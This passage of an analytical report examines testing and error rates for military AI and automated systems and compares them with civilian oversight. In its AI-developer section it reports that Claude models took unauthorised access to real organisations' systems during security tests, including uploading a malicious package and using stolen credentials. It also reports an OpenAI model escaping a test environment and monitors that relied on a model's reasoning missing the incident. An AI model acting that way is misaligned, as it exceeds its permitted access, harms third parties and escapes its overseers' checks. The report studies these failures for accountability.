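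*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot system misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and warnings about it did not reach crew training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to do so.

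Hawley writes that the test results had so little effect because the Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. When crews made mistakes in tests, officials tended to call them isolated training problems that units could fix later, and most went unfixed. Hawley specialises in human performance and might be expected to stress it, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and better displays and training.

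It is hard to give operators more control when they have only ten seconds. The Army tried adding a larger command team with a better picture of the airspace, along with new software. In the operational test of these changes, engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not been properly trained for the test, so it is hard to tell which faults were the new design's and which were the crews'. The request to release the software to units nevertheless said that all was well and mostly ignored these results.

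### Drone boats off California, 2025

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat ran into it at speed, according to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of the collision, in which the moving boat hits a wave and rides up.

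Weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, and that the boats' onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety.

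Tests are supposed to uncover faults like these before the systems are used in war. The towing accident is more worrying than the collision, because a safety analysis should have covered what would happen if the drone's engine started under tow. A physical lock on the throttle might have prevented the accident.

The timing was also poor, because the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. A fault that needed new hardware could have meant altering many finished boats. In April the Navy's buying office had publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled the boats. Under the formula for trials with no failures, one success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that a system works more than 5 per cent of the time.

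### Maven's measured accuracy

The Pentagon first sent Maven's software to special operations troops in Somalia in 2017. The troops found it useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare's account of a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report by Manson. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30 per cent.

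A detector that is worse than a person can still be useful. If the figures mean the share of tanks found, and if people and the software miss different tanks, the two together would find

1 − (0.16 × 0.40) ≈ 94 per cent

In practice they would probably miss many of the same tanks, such as those under trees, so the gain would be smaller. The figures also don't cover false alarms, which matter more for civilians.

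Measurement did reveal this weakness, and commanders who know that the detector performs worse in snow can add analysts in winter or stop using it. But the figures are more than two years old and predate much of Maven's present software, so they may badly understate what it can do now. In a podcast interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman complained that the government will not tell the public how its main AI systems work, or whether they work at all.

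### The accuracy check on Lavender

Israel's military has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand early in the war and judged about 90 per cent correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

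The sample was large enough for its purpose. If staff checked 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. But a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and a 20-second check of each person's sex would not remove the men among them.

Like any score against human labels, the check measured only agreement with the analysts. It did not test whether the person was at home alone or with a family when the bomb fell. One officer told the magazine that the number of names depended on how strictly the army defined a militant. If the army loosened that definition after the check, the 90 per cent figure would no longer apply.

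The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No official inquiry has publicly settled the dispute. If the officers are right, the army measured the errors in testing and accepted them.

### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

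The scale of AI-supported targeting in the US campaign against Iran is fairly well established. Stanley, the CDAO's chief, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that the campaign lasted 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day. They also write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

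A higher figure, 5,000 a day, is the number of targets Maven can process. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If the military had struck 5,000 targets every day, the total would have been 190,000.

The claims about speed are less clear. Stanley's statement says in one place that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different tasks. Neither shows how long a person spent checking each target, and the statement gives no error rate.

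A fast campaign does not prove that the checks were careless. If 50 reviewers were on duty at all times, one of them could spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, or about 14 minutes on each of 5,000. The actual number of reviewers is not public. Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Maven has kept gaining users since the campaign. Stanley reported over 50,000 in May, and by September there were more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

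### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 an airstrike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October.

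Most of what is publicly known about the investigators' findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. News summaries of their account in Chinese (凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026) and Russian (Ведомости, *Bloomberg*, 2026) both list out-of-date intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in AI as causes.

The most detailed evidence points to old data. American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to the Chinese summary, American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The correct information existed for almost seven years without reaching the record that targeting staff used.

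Human review also failed, since nobody noticed the mistake in time. Officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

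The role of AI output is unknown. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. That could mean that a model identified the building, or that the software passed on a database entry that people had made years before. It is also not publicly known whether Claude was involved. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show what the person checked.

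Some commentators drew conclusions well before these details came out. In March, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). The evidence since then points more firmly to an outdated record and weak checking than to a model error.

Testing Maven's object detectors on fresh images could not have revealed the stale record, but a test of the whole targeting process might have. Testers could plant 100 outdated entries in an exercise and count how many the software or the staff caught. It is not publicly known whether anyone had run such a test. Even a good result would leave some risk in a campaign this large. If one record in 1,000 was dangerously out of date and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, about one of the 13,000 strikes would still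 rely on such a record.

### When operators defer to machines

Automation bias is psychologists' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice. Hawley traces the Patriot crews' automation bias to decisions made years before the war. As engineers automated more of the system, the operators' job changed from controlling it to supervising it, but the Army still trained them with rote drills. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War also strengthened a culture of reacting fast and trusting the system without question.

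Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models could make the problem worse, because they give articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

People do not always defer to machines, though. The troops in Somalia switched Maven off. The officers on the Vincennes trusted their colleagues' shouted reports over a correct readout, and might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the machine more. Crews can match their trust to a machine's performance only if someone has measured that performance and told them the results.

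Deference also means that a more accurate model can lead to more wrong strikes. Suppose a model mislabels 5 per cent of targets and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, so 1 per cent of targets remain mislabelled after review. A better version mislabels 2 per cent, but reviewers come to trust it and catch 40 per cent of its errors, so 1.2 per cent remain mislabelled. Testers would miss this if they scored only the model or ended the trial before reviewers came to trust it.

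### Where the faults lay

The Iran and Lavender entries in this table rest on press reports, and Israel's military disputes those about Lavender:

| Case | Model or software | Interface | Data | Rules of use and training | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone boats | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly | Unknown |
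| Lavender | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Minab school | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The Vincennes is marked "partly" because the inquiry found that ships in the Gulf lacked good information on airline traffic. For Patriot, the data fault was the failure to identify friendly aircraft by radio.

Rules of use and training contributed to at least four of the five cases, the model or software to three, and time pressure to three. These counts cannot give a failure rate, because they cover only cases that became public. Investigators may also find it easier to blame a procedure than to explain an algorithm. Still, the counts suggest that a programme that tests only its model will miss much of what goes wrong.

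Testing had different results in each case:

- On the Vincennes, earlier exercises apparently missed the problem, because they did not put crews under enough realistic pressure near civilian traffic.
- With Patriot, tests found the misclassification before the war, and the Army did not fully correct it.
- With the drone boats, the tests themselves exposed the faults.
- With Lavender, staff reportedly measured the error rate and the army accepted it.
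- For the Minab strike, it is unknown whether anyone had tested how the targeting process handled outdated records.

More testing would probably have helped the Vincennes' crew. It would have done less for the aircrew Patriot shot down, because the Army already had the warning. Those aircrew needed an official who could hold back the software, or forbid its automatic use around friendly aircraft, until Patriot crews had shown they could catch its mistakes.

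## How the record compares with civilian practice

Testers found that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the Army then decided for itself whether to keep using it. An airliner's manufacturer cannot make that decision alone, because a government regulator has to approve the design before it carries passengers. But civilian industries differ widely, and some check less before use than the armed forces do:

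| | Standard before use | Who checks | What they must report | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Limits on the probability of failure | A government regulator | Accidents and serious incidents | Accidents per flight hour |
| Driverless cars (US) | No federal test of driving | The company, and some states | Crashes | Crashes per mile |
| Medical devices (US) | Evidence of safety, or similarity to an existing device | A government regulator | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Counts of reports |
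| Frontier AI models | Mostly the developer's own | The developer and evaluators it works with | Some serious incidents | Test scores and accounts of incidents |
| US military AI | Realistic tests and formal acceptance of risk | Mostly the department itself | Some matters, to Congress | Mostly unpublished |

### Airliners

US and European regulators require any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single fault can cause such a failure.

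The figure came from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the total equally among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour

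No test could confirm this for software, because under the rule for error-free trials it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers can calculate a figure for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but for software, regulators look at how carefully the developers worked. DO-178C, the usual standard, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For 30 of the 71, someone who did not do the work must check it.

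The military's software criticality index also ties the amount of work to the consequences of failure. But a military programme that cannot do the work can record a High risk and ask an official to accept it. A civil manufacturer would have to win an exemption from the regulator, which does not need the aircraft.

This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing. Its oversight was little help because it accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct a fault in a new flight-control function. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Army had made a similar assumption about Patriot's operators.

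Learned models fit poorly into civil certification because engineers must trace each piece of software to a written requirement. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed rules in November 2025. It started with systems that assist people or work alongside them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also begins with low-risk uses, and it separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a development process for fixed models.

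All of this work leaves the hardest cases until later, as the Pentagon's manual for operational tests does. But if civil regulators have no accepted way to assess a technique, a manufacturer will struggle to get approval to use it in flight. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave generative AI to more than a million users after leaving it out of the manual.

### Driverless cars

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not driving decisions in traffic. Some states, such as California, also require permits for driverless cars. The main federal control applies once the cars are on the road, where a standing order from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes, including minor ones.

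These reports make it possible to calculate a crash rate. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about three such crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

Outsiders can check safety claims like Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, describes its own study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the study found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. The rate for all crashes was 68 per cent lower overall, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was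 small.

The results also depend on how crashes are counted. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles, so the comparison would omit a crash in which a motorcyclist swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a wall.

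Mandatory reporting still depends on companies being honest. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The omission could be discovered because other people had seen the crash and a regulator could demand the video.

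### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised more than a thousand that use AI. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. A program that marks possible tumours on scans may therefore reach hospitals after tests on stored images, without a trial of how doctors use it. The Pentagon's rules are stricter on this point, because operational testing has ordinary users operate the system.

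The FDA handles retraining better than Directive 3000.09 does. A manufacturer can submit a plan that sets out which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain the tumour detector on images from a new scanner, provided that the detector still finds as many tumours in a test set the developers have never seen. A similar plan for a weapon's detector could specify in advance which updates need another review, which the directive does not do.

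Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports but warns that they cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people used each device. Requiring incident reports therefore does not produce an error rate unless someone also counts the uses.

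### AI developers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a British safety case. It makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and supports them with arguments and evidence. It also lists the assessment's weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires safety cases but does not routinely publish them.

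Anthropic has also published detailed accounts of its failures. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Nine days before that report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

In the tests, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

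In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and corrected its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic made this correction in less than two months, while the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike after eight months.

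Anthropic was open about its tests, but its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and offered no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. One or two runs would probably have exposed the fault if anyone had thought of the scenario.

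Anthropic also found that a set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated. An operator who approves whatever a targeting model highlights is a weak safeguard for the same reason, since the operator is relying on the output of the model being checked.

#### Outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or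 redact their review, though it made no redactions.

Evaluators had much more access in a later assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But the terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic because it thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

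METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates, while DOT&E's independence has a legal basis. DOT&E therefore has much the stronger formal position, even with its reduced staff. However, anyone can read METR's disagreement with Anthropic, while few people can read a disagreement DOT&E has about a classified system. The Pentagon could adopt METR's rule on redactions without revealing secrets. Under that rule, a public summary would state whether its conclusion depends on evidence that readers cannot see.

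Civilian testers are starting to use hidden test data, as military testers already do. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the US standards institute that grades models on exclusive data.

### Accident rates in the air

Aircraft accident rates are the best long-run measure of military safety. The armed forces count Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, per 100,000 flight hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*, a mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, costs at least $2.5 million or destroys an aircraft.

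The rate for all the services rose 55 per cent between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, according to Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The underlying rates come from Particle.news' *Pentagon Data Shows 55% Rise in Deadliest Military Flight Mishaps Since 2020*. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives separate figures for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The Army's average comes from the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025) and the Navy's rate from the Naval Safety Command (2026). The civil figures are approximate recent levels in the statistics of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil accidents:

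| Aircraft | Period | Events per 100,000 flight hours | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, all services | Fiscal 2020 | 1.30 | Class A mishaps |
| US military, all services | Fiscal 2024, to July | 2.02 | Class A mishaps |
| Air Force, crewed | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 | Class A mishaps |
| Air Force, uncrewed | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 | Class A mishaps |
| Army | Average, fiscal 2019–23 | 0.84 | Class A mishaps |
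| Navy, crewed and uncrewed | Fiscal 2025 | 1.60 | Class A mishaps |
| US private and other general aviation | Recent years | About 5 | All civil accidents |
| US scheduled airlines | Recent years | 0.1 to 0.2 | All civil accidents |

The recent trend is mixed. The services had 54 Class A aviation mishaps in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in fiscal 2025. By late May 2026 the Air Force was having its best year of the decade, but by late July accidents across all the services had passed the 2025 total (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows*). The Navy had 16 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2026, its most since 2014 (Walsh, 2026, *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*).

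The Navy had 12 in 2025. If its underlying average stayed at 12 a year, chance would produce 16 or more in about one year in six, so the rise may not mean much by itself.

#### Are drones more dangerous than crewed aircraft?

In fiscal 2023 the Air Force's drones had about 2.5 times as many Class A mishaps per flight hour as its crewed aircraft (2.91 ÷ 1.18). This does not necessarily mean that removing the pilot makes flying more dangerous.

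The comparison depends on whether mishaps are counted per flight hour or per flight. Take-off and landing carry much of the risk, and a large drone can stay up for most of a day. If an average flight lasts 16 hours for a drone and 2 hours for a crewed aircraft, the drones have about 47 mishaps per 100,000 flights and the crewed aircraft about 2.4, a 20-fold difference.

The definition of a Class A mishap, however, makes drones look less safe. A drone has nobody on board, so most of its Class A mishaps qualify because of cost or the loss of the aircraft. If the Air Force counted only deaths, its drones would probably look much safer than its crewed aircraft.

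The missions differ too. Fighter pilots practise low flying and mock combat, while drones circle for hours, sometimes in places too dangerous for a crew. Mishap rates leave out losses to enemy fire. The Air Force had at least 12 further drone mishaps after October 2022, and militias shot down several more drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*.

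None of this measures how well AI performs, because people fly most of these drones by remote control, and investigators linked the Mediterranean crash to a worn ring with a history of failures.

#### Military and civil rates

Military flying also has a lower recorded rate than private flying, at about 2 events per 100,000 hours against about 5, but the two rates cover different events. A civil accident includes any serious injury or substantial damage, such as a badly bent wing on a light aircraft. The military threshold is usually higher, but not always. Damage to one engine of a fighter could cost $3 million and be a Class A mishap, while civil rules generally do not treat damage to a single engine as substantial.

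Comparing fatal accidents is fairer. The services had 222 Class A mishaps and 90 deaths between fiscal 2020 and July 2024. At most 41 per cent of the mishaps were fatal, since each fatal mishap killed at least one person. The fatal mishap rate was therefore probably below 0.8 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with a little under 1 for general aviation. Most of the apparent gap came from differences in definitions. Airlines are far safer than either, but they fly between prepared airports, avoid bad weather and do not come under fire.

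War distorts the record more, because combat losses don't count as mishaps. By late May 2026 the Air Force had recorded 11 Class A mishaps for the year but had lost 14 aircraft, many of them in the war with Iran. A service can therefore have its safest year of the decade by this measure while losing more aircraft than usual. The same rule could hide AI failures. If a drone crashes because an enemy jammed its navigation, the Air Force may record a combat loss and not a failure of the software that should have coped with jamming.

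The Pentagon publishes even these figures irregularly. It gave Congress the 2020–24 rates after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for them, and the Air Force's public data on mishaps involving the MQ-9, its main armed drone, stopped at 2021. In January 2026 the Pentagon set up a task force on aviation mishaps but did not announce it, and Hegseth mentioned it in written testimony in April.

### Why military AI has no error rate

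Calculating an error rate requires the number of wrong outputs and the total number of outputs. Neither figure appears to be public for any US military AI system in combat.

An error rate depends on which total the errors are divided by. Suppose a targeting system detects a million objects in a campaign, staff nominate 10,000 of them as targets, and pilots strike 1,000. If wrong labels cause ten bad strikes, the error rate is 1 in 100 strikes, 1 in 1,000 nominated targets or 1 in 100,000 detections. All three rates are accurate, but a contractor would quote the lowest and a critic the highest. The Pentagon has published a total of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran, but not how many of those began with an AI output.

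Anthropic's searches show how much the choice of denominator can matter. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six test runs, or one run in 23,500. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found seven such runs, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the model probably had no chance to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. The most useful denominator would be the number of security tests with an open internet connection, which Anthropic's summary does not give.

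The number of errors, or numerator, is just as hard to get. The armed forces classify many incidents, and the public mostly learns of mistakes that are too large to hide. The world learned of the school in Minab within days. If a missile hits a farmer's empty lorry in a remote valley, perhaps only the farmer will know that it was a mistake. Car crashes are easier to count because they usually involve two drivers and two insurers and lead to a police report.

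Sometimes even the military cannot find out whether an AI system made an error. Video can confirm that a missile destroyed a lorry without showing what the lorry carried, and the explosion may destroy the evidence. Missed targets leave even less evidence. An inquiry may also find that old data, a careless reviewer and a model all contributed, and someone then has to decide whether the case counts as an AI error.

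The department could estimate an error rate without settling every case. Each quarter, a separate team could recheck a random sample of 1,000 AI-supported target nominations against all the available intelligence. The same kind of check would work for NGA's image detections. It would not catch missed targets or mistakes that the available intelligence could not reveal, but it would provide a denominator. The department could publish the rate without revealing which vehicles the model confuses, just as the services already publish accident rates for aircraft whose weaknesses they keep secret.

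### Where the armed forces do better and worse

The Pentagon's rules call for, among other things, realistic trials with ordinary users and tests against an enemy who adapts before a system is used, which civilian regulators often do not require. A driverless car has to cope with careless drivers, but few people spend years working out how to make it crash. Anthropic might have caught its models' behaviour earlier if it had tested them in a setting as messy as the real internet.

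A named official must also sign to accept the remaining risk. No federal official does this when a company releases a chatbot or new driving software. The signature gives investigators someone to question later, although a waiver can remove some of the checks the official would rely on. The public cannot see how often programmes meet these requirements.

Outside checks are weaker in the military than in civil aviation. The FAA approves civil aircraft and the NTSB investigates crashes. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can criticise its decisions, as it did after the 737 MAX crashes. Military services usually investigate their own accidents, as in the Vincennes case. Inspectors general and Congress can investigate military failures, but they do not routinely examine each one.

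Secrecy explains only part of this difference. Investigators with security clearances could work for an independent body and report in secret to Congress. The public would still learn little, but the people who approved a system would no longer judge its failures.

People harmed by military AI also have far less chance of compensation than people harmed by civilian systems. A passenger hurt in a driverless car can sue the company, and both sides can use the crash report. Civilian law also has gaps. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many lawsuits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, but the injured patients at least know which device harmed them. A farmer abroad who is harmed because a detector mislabelled their lorry will probably never learn that software was involved, and has little prospect of suing the US government. The Pentagon can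 make condolence payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but it decides whether to pay and how much.
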